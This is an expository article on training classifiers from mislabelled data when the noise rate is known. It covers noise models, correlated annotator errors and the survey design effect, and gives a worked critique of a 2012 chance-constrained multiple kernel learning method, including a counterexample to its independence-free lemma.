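# Learning classifiers from mislabelled data when the noise rate is known: chance constraints and correlated errors

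## Wrong labels, known noise rates and errors that occur together

Binary classification is the task of sorting inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A program learns to do this from training examples, each an input paired with a label that names its class. The people or programs that supply the labels make mistakes. The theory of learning from mislabelled data is about when a program can still learn a good classifier, meaning a rule that assigns new inputs to their correct class. Its standard starting point is a model that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, in which each label is flipped independently with the same probability.

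People who train classifiers often know roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Some methods use that number to correct the measure of error that training minimises. Others look for the classifier that contradicts the fewest labels, discard suspicious examples, or guard against the worst possible placement of a fixed number of wrong labels. Another approach imposes a chance constraint, a requirement that may fail with at most a stated small probability. The guarantees behind these methods depend on how many labels are wrong and, less obviously, on whether the errors occur together, as they do when an annotator misreads the instructions, which can mislabel a hundred examples at once.

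### Training by minimising average loss

Each input x has a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Many classifiers compute a score f(x) and predict the class from its sign. A loss measures how badly the score fits the label. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the label and 0 otherwise. Its average over the training set is the share of labels that differ from the predicted class. Choosing the classifier with the lowest average is called minimising disagreements, or empirical risk minimisation.

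The 0–1 loss is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1, so it has no slope that a training algorithm can use. Practical methods often replace it with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label and f(x) is the classifier's score. The hinge loss is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. An input that truly belongs to class +1 and has a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0 if it is labelled correctly. If an annotator labels it −1, the loss is 3, and at a score of 5 it would be 6. A wrong label therefore adds the most loss where the classifier is confidently right, and training that minimises the average loss will change the classifier to reduce it.

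*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a classifier's risk, which is its error rate against the true classes, from its disagreement rate, which is its error rate against the supplied labels, right or wrong. The goal is low risk, but a training algorithm can measure only disagreements.

### What it means to know the noise rate

The noise rate q is the probability that a randomly chosen training label is wrong. The usual way to learn q is an audit, in which someone compares a sample of the labels with trusted ones. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise researchers to obtain these "gold" labels under written guidelines, ideally from domain experts. They also recommend balancing the sample across categories and keeping it separate from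 any training data.

A balanced audit sample is informative about rare categories, but its raw error rate is not q. Suppose nine tenths of the labels name class −1 and 5% of those are wrong, while the remaining tenth name class +1 and 40% of those are wrong. A sample with equal numbers of each shows 22.5% errors, but weighting the two error rates by how common the labels are gives a q of 8.5%. Fang and colleagues also warn that carefully made gold labels may contain errors, so the measured error rate may partly reflect the auditors' own mistakes. Diochnos describes a way to estimate q without trusted labels. If the errors are independent and some available classifier is perfect, the lowest rate at which any available classifier disagrees with the labels settles near q with enough data.

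"The noise rate is 10%" can mean three things. It can mean that qᵢ, the probability that label i is wrong, is 10% for every label. It can mean that the expected fraction of wrong labels, q, is 10%, where q is the average of the qᵢ. Or it can mean that the realised noise fraction, w, is 10%, where w is the fraction of labels in the data set that are actually wrong. In a data set of 1,000 labels, exactly 100 would then be wrong.

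The individual probabilities fix the expected fraction, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are connected. The reverse does not hold. An expected fraction of 10% is compatible with a 10% risk on every label, and equally with a 20% risk on half the labels and none on the rest. Neither fact fixes the realised count. If eᵢ is 1 when label i is wrong and 0 otherwise, the variance of the number of wrong labels is

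Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of labels. Independence makes every covariance zero, and w then stays close to q in a large data set. When errors tend to occur together the covariances are positive, and since n labels form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, even small ones can swamp the first sum.

### Models of how labels go wrong

Theorists use a series of models for label errors, each of which allows worse errors than the one before. Under random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability q, which must be below one half because at one half the labels would carry no information. Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each true class. For example, a screening test might miss 20% of sick patients and wrongly flag 2% of healthy ones. The usual condition, as Diochnos gives it, is that the two rates add up to less than one,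 so one of them may exceed one half.

Under Massart noise, errors are still independent, but the probability of an error can depend on the input. For example, annotators may mislabel borderline cases more often. The probability must stay under a fixed bound below one half, so the correct label is the more likely one for every input.

Under malicious classification noise, each label independently becomes open to change with probability q, and an adversary then decides whether to change it, taking into account everything that has happened so far. Diochnos observes that this generally produces fewer wrong labels than random classification noise at the same q, because the adversary can only choose to leave some of these labels correct. A flip budget instead sets a maximum number of wrong labels and lets the adversary put them on any examples. Diochnos treats such budgets as poisoning attacks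 rather than noise because the adversary picks the targets.

Each of these noise models is at least nearly a special case of the next. Class-conditional noise with both rates below a half is a case of Massart noise, because the true class is a function of the input. An adversary under malicious classification noise can imitate Massart noise by changing only some of the labels that the coin allows it to change. In a large data set of n examples, an adversary with a flip budget slightly above qn can do nearly everything possible under malicious classification noise, because independent coins rarely allow many more than qn changes.

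The choice of noise model affects practical results as well as proofs. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built 90 benchmark settings by blurring, distorting or otherwise degrading inputs and having a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in these settings in ways they did not at comparable noise levels when the errors came from fallible raters.

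### Errors that depend on features and errors that depend on each other

Most of the models above differ in what makes a particular label likely to be wrong. People often confuse this with a separate question, whether one wrong label makes others more likely to be wrong.

Errors are feature-dependent when their probability varies with the features of the example. For example, a thousand annotators might each label a different photograph, with a 30% chance of error if it is blurred and a 2% chance if it is sharp. Once we know which photographs are blurred, learning that one label is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. The errors are therefore independent given the features, as in Massart noise.

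Labelling errors can be correlated even when they do not depend on the features. An annotator who has the answer keys reversed mislabels easy and hard examples alike, so finding one mistake suggests that the rest of that annotator's labels may be wrong too. A shared guideline or a labelling model used for the whole data set can have the same effect on a larger scale. Errors can also depend on both the features and each other. If a guideline is unclear about sarcasm, sarcastic messages are at risk of being mislabelled while literal ones are not, and the errors on sarcastic messages tend to occur together.

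Common terminology describes what the risk of error in a single label depends on, but not whether errors occur together. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses a standard scheme that divides noise into "completely at random", which depends on nothing, "at random", which depends on the class, and "not at random", which also depends on the features. In crowd labelling, careless slips are "completely at random" and errors on hard examples are "not at random". The errors of the annotator with the reversed keys also count as "completely at random", even though they occur together and nearly every guarantee for that kind of noise assumes independent errors.

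Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divided the errors in real annotations into those due to the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and temporary lapses from causes such as tiredness. Four annotators labelled 500 language-inference items, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, and judged the labels again two months later. When the consensus label was taken as correct, the log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds of labelling. Errors therefore depended more on the item than on the annotator, though annotators also differed in how likely they were to make them.

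The proportions reverse when each annotator's own later verdict is the standard. The spread was then 1.19 between annotators and only 0.05 between items. Four annotators are too few for precise figures, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that how errors cluster depends partly on what counts as an error.

### Ten annotators

In a small example, ten annotators supply 1,000 labels, 100 each. Each annotator independently has a 10% chance of swapping the two classes, which makes all 100 of their labels wrong. Annotators who don't swap them make no mistakes.

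The arrangement, in which many people label the data but each example gets only one label, is realistic. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, object that most noise models assume a single process for the whole data set, when different people label different parts of it. They simulated this with ten labellers, some of them deliberately adversarial, on a set of handwritten digits. The all-or-nothing swap is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic exact.

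Any given label is wrong with probability 10%, so q is 10% and the expected number of wrong labels is 100. Independent errors at the same rate would give the same two figures but differ in almost every other way.

| | Independent errors | Ten annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong labels | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 94.9 |
| 95th percentile | about 116 | 300 |
| Chance of 200 or more wrong labels | less than 1 in 10¹⁹ | 26% |

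Each label contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance, for a total of 90 and a standard deviation of 9.5. One annotator's labels are all right or all wrong together, so each pair of them also has a covariance of 0.09. There are 49,500 such pairs, and twice the sum of their covariances is 8,910, which raises the variance from 90 to 9,000. The number of wrong labels is therefore always a multiple of 100. It is zero with probability 35%, 100 with probability 39%, 200 with probability 19%, and 300 or more with probability 7%.

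Malicious classification noise does not cover this case, despite the freedom it gives the adversary. The chance that all ten annotators swap the classes is one in ten billion. But under this noise model, an adversary can get 1,000 wrong labels only if 1,000 independent coins all come up heads, which has a probability of less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for any q below one half.

In the example, an auditor who checks 200 of the 1,000 labels, picked at random, can estimate w with a standard error of about two percentage points, however the errors cluster. If the auditor instead uses last year's data, which came from ten other annotators, the audit estimates last year's w. That figure has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points as an estimate of q, even if the auditor checked every label.

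Records of who labelled each example would mostly solve this problem, since checking a few labels per annotator would expose the swaps. Dawson and Polikar's own method uses such records. The problem is harder when a data set lacks these records, or when the errors share a cause that isn't tied to particular annotators, such as an ambiguous sentence in the instructions.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem with interviewers and neighbourhoods. Their measure of it is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. For clusters of m observations each, with correlation ρ between two observations in the same cluster,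 it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. In the ten-annotator example, m is 100 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 100 and the 1,000 labels are worth about ten independent ones. The standard deviation grows by a factor of 10, the square root of the design effect, from 9.5 to 94.9.

Even correlations far below 1 greatly increase the variance when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of a correlation of 0.01, which barely affects the variance with 10 observations per cluster, about doubles it with 100, and multiplies it by eleven with 1,000. Real annotators' errors may well be correlated to a similar degree. Chew and colleagues found a spread of 0.30 between annotators at an error rate near 18%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.013 between two errors by the same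 person, and a design effect of 2.3 if each person supplies 100 labels.

Sensitive or confusing questions can produce much higher correlations. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* (Footman, 2021) notes that interviewer correlations in face-to-face surveys are mostly below 2%. In the study's own 20,016 interviews from Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan, the correlation for a question about having ended a pregnancy ranged from 7% to 24%. With a correlation of 24% and 100 labels per annotator, 1,000 labels would be worth about 40 independent ones.

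The effective sample size describes variance and supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats substituting it for the true sample size in a binomial calculation as a first-order heuristic, which matters to anyone who needs the probability of a rare disaster and not just a typical spread. The effective sample size also depends on the question being asked of the data. In a document experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows carried as much information as 217 independent observations about the median and 621 about the 95th percentile. Likewise, the ten annotators' labels count as ten independent observations when the question is how many labels are wrong, but the 1,000 inputs may still be 1,000 independent draws for a question about the inputs alone.

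### Who labels which examples

The ten-annotator example has two variants, which differ in how the examples are assigned to the annotators. Every number given so far is the same in both, but what a classifier can learn from the data is different.

In one variant, a coordinator assigns the examples to annotators at random. If two annotators then swap the classes, the 200 wrong labels are spread evenly across every kind of input. Within this data set, the errors look like random classification noise at a rate of 20%. Among similar inputs, the correct label will usually outnumber the wrong one as long as fewer than five annotators swap the classes, and the chance that five or more do so is only 0.16%.

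In the other variant, each annotator receives all the examples on one of ten topics. A single swap makes every label on that topic wrong, leaving no correct labels there to offset the errors. A classifier that fits its training labels perfectly will misclassify the whole topic, even though w is only 10%. Before labelling starts, every topic has the same 10% risk, so the errors do not depend on features. Once the swaps have happened, the errors depend entirely on the topic. The error rate is zero on some topics and 100% on the others, far above what the Massart condition allows.

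Survey researchers call random allocation an interpenetrated design. *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* describes it as expensive and difficult to organise, and notes that without it the correlation within an interviewer's responses no longer measures the interviewer's influence alone. Footman had one interviewer per area, and so could not entirely separate the effect of the interviewer from that of the area. An auditor who finds many errors on one topic has the same problem if a single annotator labelled all of it, because the annotator may have been careless or the topic may be hard.

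## A chance-constrained classifier from 2012

Most methods for learning from wrong labels assume that errors are independent, which rules out cases like the ten annotators. Yang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Kernel Learning from Noisy Labels by Stochastic Programming*, presented a method that, by their account, does not need this assumption. The user must supply the noise rate q, which must be below one half, and very little else. The method puts a chance constraint on the loss from the correct labels. Because nobody knows which labels are correct, it trains the classifier against the worst case.

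### Multiple kernel learning

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by a width parameter. A kernel classifier scores a new input by comparing it with the training examples. Similar examples labelled +1 raise the score, and those labelled −1 lower it.

The results depend heavily on the choice of kernel. Multiple kernel learning makes that choice part of the training. It starts from m candidate kernels, learns a component fⱼ for each, and adds the components to get the score f(x). Training minimises

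(λ/2)(Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖)² + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the hinge loss on example i, ‖fⱼ‖ is the size of component j, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises complicated classifiers and tends to shrink the components of unhelpful kernels to exactly zero.

The method handles noise only through the losses, not the kernels, so its noise handling would work equally well with a simple linear classifier.

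### From a chance constraint to weights on the losses

We can also write the same training problem as minimising the penalty plus a number t, subject to the average loss being at most t. The two forms are equivalent because the best t equals the average loss, but the second lets us express uncertainty about the labels in the constraint.

Let ξᵢ be 1 if label i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The loss that matters is (1/n) Σ ξᵢℓᵢ, which counts only the correct labels. Yang and colleagues treat the ξᵢ as random and require that

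Pr[(1/n) Σ ξᵢℓᵢ > t] ≤ ε.

The loss on the correct labels can therefore exceed t with probability at most ε. This makes training a stochastic programming problem, an optimisation problem in which some quantities are random.

The probability in the constraint depends on the joint distribution of all the ξᵢ, which includes how errors occur together, and knowing q does not reveal that. The authors' way round this is a tail bound, an upper limit on the probability that a random sum strays far from its expected value. If pᵢ is the probability that label i is correct, the expected loss on the correct labels is (1/n) Σ pᵢℓᵢ. Changing a single ξᵢ changes the sum by at most ℓᵢ/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tail bound, converts these maximum changes into a limit: the sum exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most exp(−2s² / Σ(ℓᵢ/n)²). Setting this limit equal to ε and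 solving for s gives the paper's Lemma 1. The chance constraint holds if

(1/n) Σ pᵢℓᵢ + (τ/n) √(Σ ℓᵢ²) ≤ t, where τ = √(½ ln(1/ε)).

With ε = 0.05, τ is 1.22. The authors write that the lemma holds "WITHOUT having to assume" that the ξᵢ are independent, and they present this as an advantage over almost all earlier work. But the standard form of McDiarmid's inequality requires independence, and the lemma fails when errors are correlated.

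The square root is awkward to optimise, so the authors replace √(Σ ℓᵢ²) with the plain sum Σ ℓᵢ, which is never smaller. The condition becomes

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ + τ)ℓᵢ ≤ t.

Any t that meets this condition also meets the one in Lemma 1, but the replacement makes the condition much stricter. If 1,000 examples each have a loss of 0.5, the square-root term is 0.02 and the new term is 0.61.

The new condition is so strict that it makes the chance constraint trivial whenever ε is below about 13.5%. In that range τ is above 1, so the condition forces t to be at least as large as the ordinary average loss. The loss on the correct labels can never exceed the loss on all the labels, so any such t satisfies the chance constraint with certainty. The constraint then holds even if the errors are correlated, but only because it would hold for any pattern of errors and any noise rate.

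The pᵢ are also unknown. The authors use Hoeffding's inequality, which treats the training examples as independent draws, to show that the average pᵢ in the training set is at most 1 − q + τ/√n with probability at least 1 − ε. They then allow every set of probabilities within this limit and train against the worst one:

minimise over f the maximum over p of (λ/2)(Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖)² + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ + τ)ℓᵢ,

where each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most (1 − q)n + τ√n.

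In small data sets, the allowance τ√n can make the constraint ineffective. If n is below (τ/q)², the limit on the sum exceeds n and excludes nothing, so the method reduces to ordinary training. With ε = 0.05, this happens below about 150 examples at a noise rate of 10%, and below about 600 at 5%.

### What the worst case does to the losses

For any given classifier, the maximum over p sets pᵢ to 1 for the largest losses until the sum reaches its limit, and to 0 for the rest, because the objective rises by ℓᵢ/n for each unit of pᵢ. Apart from the allowance τ√n, this gives full weight to the (1 − q)n largest losses and drops the qn smallest, which come from the examples whose labels the classifier fits best.

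Suppose q is 0.2 and a classifier has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0, each on a fifth of a data set large enough to make the allowance negligible. The 3.0 comes from mislabelled inputs that the classifier confidently gets right, with a score of 2. Dropping the 0.1 gives the worst case, (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 3.0)/5 = 0.78. Dropping the 3.0 gives the most favourable case, 0.20, which here is the loss on the correct labels.

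The method adds τ to every weight. With ε = 0.05, the four larger losses get a weight of 2.22 and the smallest gets 1.22. The wrong label has 20% of the total weight in ordinary training, 25% in the worst case without τ and 22% with it. The full objective is the worst-case loss plus τ times the ordinary average loss, so adding τ makes the method more like ordinary training. A smaller ε makes τ larger, so the noise rate has less influence on training when the user asks for more certainty.

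Comparing this classifier with a second one shows the effect on training. The second classifier also gets every input right, but its scores have a magnitude of only 0.2, so its loss is 0.8 on each correct label and 1.2 on the wrong one.

| | Confident classifier | Timid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on correct labels | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Loss on the wrong label | 3.0 | 1.2 |
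| Most favourable case | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Worst case without τ | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Worst case with τ (ε = 0.05) | 1.76 | 1.80 |

Lower values are better. The timid classifier does better on only one of the four measures, the worst case without τ, and its loss on the correct labels is over three times as high.

At higher noise rates, minimising the worst-case loss can produce a classifier that makes no predictions. Suppose errors are independent at rate q and a classifier gives every input a score with the right sign and size s, where s is at most 1. Its ordinary average loss is 1 − (1 − 2q)s, which falls as s grows for any q below one half. Its worst-case loss without τ is (1 − q) − (1 − 3q)s, which falls as s grows only if q is below one third. When q is above one third, a score of 0 for every input minimises the worst-case loss. Including τ at ε = 0.05 raises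 this threshold from one third to 41%.

The worst case without τ is also called the average top-k loss, the mean of the k largest losses, with k = (1 − q)n. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) proved a condition in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* that leads to the same threshold of one third. For a broad class of losses, minimising the average top-k loss gives every score the right sign if k/n is larger than the lowest expected loss any classifier can reach. For the hinge loss, that lowest value is twice the lowest possible error rate. When labels are wrong at rate q, no classifier can disagree with fewer than a fraction q of them on average, so the condition becomes 1 − q > 2q.

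Fan and colleagues designed the loss for a different purpose, to protect small groups of examples. Minimising the average loss can produce a classifier that fits a rare group poorly and a large one slightly better. Their method in effect subtracts a threshold from every loss and counts only the positive remainders, so examples the classifier already fits well stop influencing it. They recommend choosing k on held-out data and note that k = 1, which minimises the single largest loss, is sensitive to outliers.

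### Arguments for and against the worst case

Yang and colleagues also considered assuming the most favourable p, but rejected this for several reasons. One is that assuming the worst p keeps the problem convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. For each fixed p the objective is convex in f, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, while the minimum usually is not.

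Another reason to use the worst case is that its loss is an upper bound on the true loss, provided the true set of correct labels is among the possibilities. In the five-loss example, the bound is 0.78 and the true loss is 0.20, so the bound is valid but loose. The authors argue that the favourable case gives no such bound without strong assumptions about the wrong labels.

They also point out that their method reduces to ordinary training when q is 0. Every pᵢ can then be 1, and the loss is the ordinary one times 1 + τ, which has the same effect as a smaller λ. The favourable case, as they tested it, does not reduce in this way, because their limit on p sets a maximum number of correct labels but no minimum. It can therefore treat labels as wrong even at q = 0. Requiring at least (1 − q)n correct labels would fix this.

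The main objection to the worst case is that the method gives full weight to large losses, which are often a sign of a wrong label. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, point out that choosing weights to maximise the loss would increase the effect of mislabelled examples, whereas their own method chooses weights that reduce the loss. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, describe the same weakness in the wider family of methods that train against a worst-case reweighting of the data. These methods are meant to prepare a classifier for future data that differ from the training data, but some of them provably give more importance to extreme training points, including corrupted ones.

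Knowing q arguably makes the objection stronger. According to *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020), the average top-k loss dilutes the influence of outliers but does not remove it, while leaving out the largest losses can remove it completely if the proportion of outliers is known. The noise rate is this kind of information, but the worst case uses it to drop the smallest losses instead of the largest.

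Some evidence points the other way. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested CreDRO, which trains a group of classifiers and gives extra weight to examples with high losses. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with noise rates of 10% and 20% spread evenly across the classes. CreDRO outperformed both a version that gave the extra weight to random examples and methods without worst-case weighting. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce erratic losses during training, while examples from rare groups have consistently high losses, so the extra weight goes mostly to the rare groups.

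If that explanation is right, it depends on the errors being scattered. When an annotator swaps the classes on a whole topic, the wrong labels agree with one another, and their losses would probably look more like those of a rare group than those of random mistakes.

### The algorithm

Training minimises the objective over the classifier and maximises it over the weights. Yang and colleagues first combine pᵢ and τ into a single weight αᵢ between 0 and 1 + τ, with a limit ρ on the sum of the weights. Each iteration adjusts the weights in a trial step, updates the classifier, and then redoes the weight adjustment using the new classifier. If the weights sum to more than ρ, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from each, stopping at zero. The final classifier is the average over all T iterations. The gap between its objective value and the optimum shrinks at a rate of O(1/T), whereas standard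 methods for objectives with sharp corners, such as the hinge loss, achieve only O(1/√T). A tenfold gain in precision therefore takes about ten times as many iterations instead of a hundred times as many. Solving the optimisation problem faster doesn't imply that the resulting classifier is good.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five small data sets, of 208 to 690 examples each, from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for comparisons. For each set they built Gaussian kernels of ten widths, both on all the features together and on each feature alone, which makes 610 kernels for the 60 features of the smallest set. They flipped each label independently with probability q, for values of q from 0 to 0.4, trained on 80% of the examples, and averaged the results over five runs.

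One baseline, SimpleMKL, treats all labels as correct, and the other assumes the most favourable p. The paper presents the accuracies in plots, without a table. It reports that the worst-case method was considerably more resilient to noise than SimpleMKL in almost all cases. The worst-case method also beat the favourable-case method, particularly at high noise rates. With no added noise, it performed about as well as SimpleMKL.

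The experiments are weak evidence for the theory behind the method, partly because they never use the noise rate. The formula for the limit on the weights is ρ = (1 − q + τ + τ/√n)n. The authors instead rescaled the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and chose ρ from six values between 0.5n and n, using a tenth of the training examples as validation data. On the same scale and with ε = 0.05, the formula would give more than 0.82n at every noise rate they tested, so half of the six values were well below its range. The experiments do show that a top-heavy loss with a tuned parameter can do well on these data sets. One of the six values, ρ = n, is ordinary training, so the tuning could also select SimpleMKL's objective.

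The samples were also small. The data set with 208 examples had about 17 for validation and about 42 for testing. The validation labels had presumably gone through the same random flipping. At 80% accuracy, a single test on 42 examples has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The experiments used only independent label flips, so they did not test whether the method handles correlated errors, as it was supposed to. The paper lists real-world noise that does not come from independent flips as future work and calls finding the noise level an open problem.

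Yang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2012) ran a larger test in a companion paper, *An Efficient Primal Dual Prox Method for Non-Smooth Optimization*, which also gives a fuller account of the algorithm. They flipped labels with probability 0.2, used the algorithm to train linear classifiers by minimising the sum of the k largest hinge losses, and compared the results with those from Liblinear, a widely used program for training linear classifiers.

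| Data set | Training examples | k | Worst-case method | Liblinear | Liblinear, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 32,561 | 200 | 83.4% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| rcv1 | 20,242 | 200 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| covtype | 571,012 | 4,000 | 73.6% | 68.7% | 75.8% |

On a9a and covtype, the method recovered most of the accuracy that Liblinear had lost to the noise, but the worst-case objective can hardly be the reason. A k of 200 is 0.6% of the a9a examples, far below the 80% that the noise rate would imply. Any classifier that contradicts at least 200 labels has at least 200 hinge losses of 1 or more, so its 200 largest losses average at least 1. A classifier that gives every input a score of 0 has an average of exactly 1 and no complexity penalty, so it is the optimum unless some classifier contradicts fewer than 200 labels. With about 6,500 flipped labels and only 123 features, no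 linear classifier could plausibly do that. The same argument applies to covtype, which has 54 features.

The useful classifiers on these two data sets must therefore have come from stopping the algorithm before it reached the optimum. The algorithm stopped once its objective was provably within 0.001 of the optimal value, but on a9a the objective starts at only 0.006, so a solution that meets this rule can easily differ from the all-zero classifier. The results may show that stopping early protects against label noise, but they do not support weighting the largest losses. The argument is inconclusive for rcv1, which has more features than examples, but there the advantage over Liblinear was only 0.4 percentage points.

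### The bound on future losses

Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues is meant to justify the worst case by limiting the classifier's expected loss on new examples. It assumes that at most qn training labels are wrong, or in other words that the realised noise fraction w is no larger than q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is then at most

max over p of Σ pᵢℓᵢ / ((1 − q)n) + [4 + √((1 + κ) ln(1/δ))] / √(κ(1 − q)n),

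where κ is shorthand for λ/(2(1 + τ)).

The first term covers the training data. At least (1 − q)n labels are correct, and the worst case over p accounts for their loss, whichever ones they are. The second term allows for the difference between the training sample and new examples, and it shrinks as n grows.

For data sets as small as those in the experiments, the second term can be too large for the bound to be useful. For the largest, which had 552 training examples, the term is about 5.8 when q = 0.2, ε and δ are both 0.05, and λ = 0.01, the value used in the paper's speed tests. A classifier that gives every input a score of 0 has an expected hinge loss of 1. Raising λ to 1 would reduce the term to about 0.6 but make the penalty on complexity a hundred times as strong.

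More data would solve that problem, but the theorem has another that more data cannot solve. Suppose q is 20%, and the labels are wrong throughout one region containing 18% of the inputs and correct everywhere else. The assumption about the number of errors holds. A flexible enough classifier can fit every training label, right or wrong, with a score of size at least 1. All the hinge losses are then zero, and so is the first term of the bound. With a small λ and enough data, training will come close to this classifier and the whole bound will be close to zero.

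Yet the classifier is wrong about every input in the region. Its scores there have the wrong sign and a size of at least 1, so each has a hinge loss of at least 2, and the expected loss on correctly labelled new examples is at least 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. Changing the weights cannot help, because the training losses are all zero.

The bound fails because the correct labels all come from the other 82% of the inputs and carry no information about the region. The argument works only if the correct labels are both numerous enough and a representative sample of all inputs. The theorem as stated does not mention the second condition. Random classification noise meets it, because independent flips at a single rate leave a random subset of the labels correct.

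In the ten-annotator example, both conditions can fail. With q = 10%, the theorem requires at most 100 wrong labels out of 1,000, which has a 74% chance of happening. Independent errors at the same rate meet this limit only 53% of the time, but assuming a noise rate of 12% raises the chance to 98%. Assuming 12% makes no difference for the ten annotators, because their errors come in blocks of 100. The user would have to assume 20% to reach a 93% chance, and 30% to reach 99%.

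If the coordinator assigned the examples at random, the correct labels are representative, as the argument requires. If the coordinator instead gave each annotator one topic, a single swap stays within the limit of 100 wrong labels but leaves a topic with no correct labels, like the region above.

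## Chance constraints and tail bounds when errors are correlated

Lemma 1 of Yang and colleagues fails when errors are correlated, and the ten-annotator example shows how badly. Several other inequalities still hold, but they give weaker bounds, and most require the user to know something about how the errors depend on each other.

### A counterexample to Lemma 1

A classifier that gives every input a score of 0 has a hinge loss of 1 on every example, whatever the label. Its loss on the correct labels, (1/n) Σ ξᵢℓᵢ, therefore equals the share of labels that are correct, 1 − w.

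In the ten-annotator example, each label is correct with probability 0.9, so the expected value of this loss is 0.9. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, τ is 1.224. The lemma adds a margin to the expected value of

(τ/n) √(Σ ℓᵢ²) = 1.224/√1,000 = 0.039.

According to the lemma, the loss on the correct labels exceeds 0.939 with probability at most 5%. The true probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, because the loss exceeds 0.939 only when no annotator swaps the classes. The loss is 1 in that case, 0.9 if one annotator swaps them, and lower if more do.

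A smaller ε makes the discrepancy larger. The threshold in the lemma stays below 1 for every ε above 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the lemma implies that the probability of a data set with no wrong labels is at most about two in a billion, although the true probability is still 35%.

The preprint and the conference version contain the same lemma and the same claim about independence. The University of Iowa's catalogue entry for the paper by Yang and colleagues lists no correction, and no published criticism of the lemma seems to exist.

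### Why the proof needs independence

Lemma 1 relies entirely on McDiarmid's inequality, which *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (Zhang, 2021) states for a function of independent random variables. The proof reveals the variables one at a time and tracks the expected value of the function given those revealed so far. It works if revealing a variable shifts this expectation by no more than changing that variable alone could change the function. Independence ensures this, because learning one variable then gives no information about the rest. In the ten-annotator example, the first label from an annotator shows whether the other 99 are right, so the expected share of correct labels differs by 0.1 depending on whether that label is right or wrong, not by the 0.001 that Lemma 1 allows for.

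The inequality becomes valid again if we use the true shifts, which are 0.1 for each annotator's first label and 0 for the other 99, because the first label determines the rest. The sum of squares in the inequality is then 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, instead of the 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 in Lemma 1. The ratio of these sums, 100, is the design effect. With the corrected sum, the probability of 200 or more wrong labels is at most exp(−2 × 0.1²/0.1) = 0.82. This is a martingale bound, because the running expectation in the proof is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. To use such a bound, the user must know how much each label could reveal about the others.

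Some martingale bounds still require independence when applied to label errors. Pelekis and Ramon (2015), in *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables*, quote one for variables whose expected value is zero whatever values the earlier ones took. If we apply it to label errors by subtracting q from each eᵢ, every label must have a probability of exactly q of being wrong, regardless of which earlier labels were wrong. Since each eᵢ can only be 0 or 1, this condition makes the errors independent.

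If each label's probability of being wrong is at most r, whatever happened before, then the number of wrong labels is no more likely to be large than if the errors were independent at rate r. With r = 15% and 1,000 labels, the probability of 200 or more wrong labels is at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.7%. The ten annotators do not satisfy this condition for any r below 1, because once an annotator gets one label wrong, their next label is certain to be wrong too.

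### What survives of the relaxed constraint

The relaxed constraint that the method uses gives each loss a weight of pᵢ + τ. In the counterexample, it requires t to be at least 0.9 + 1.224 ≈ 2.12. The chance constraint therefore holds trivially, as it does whenever τ is at least 1.

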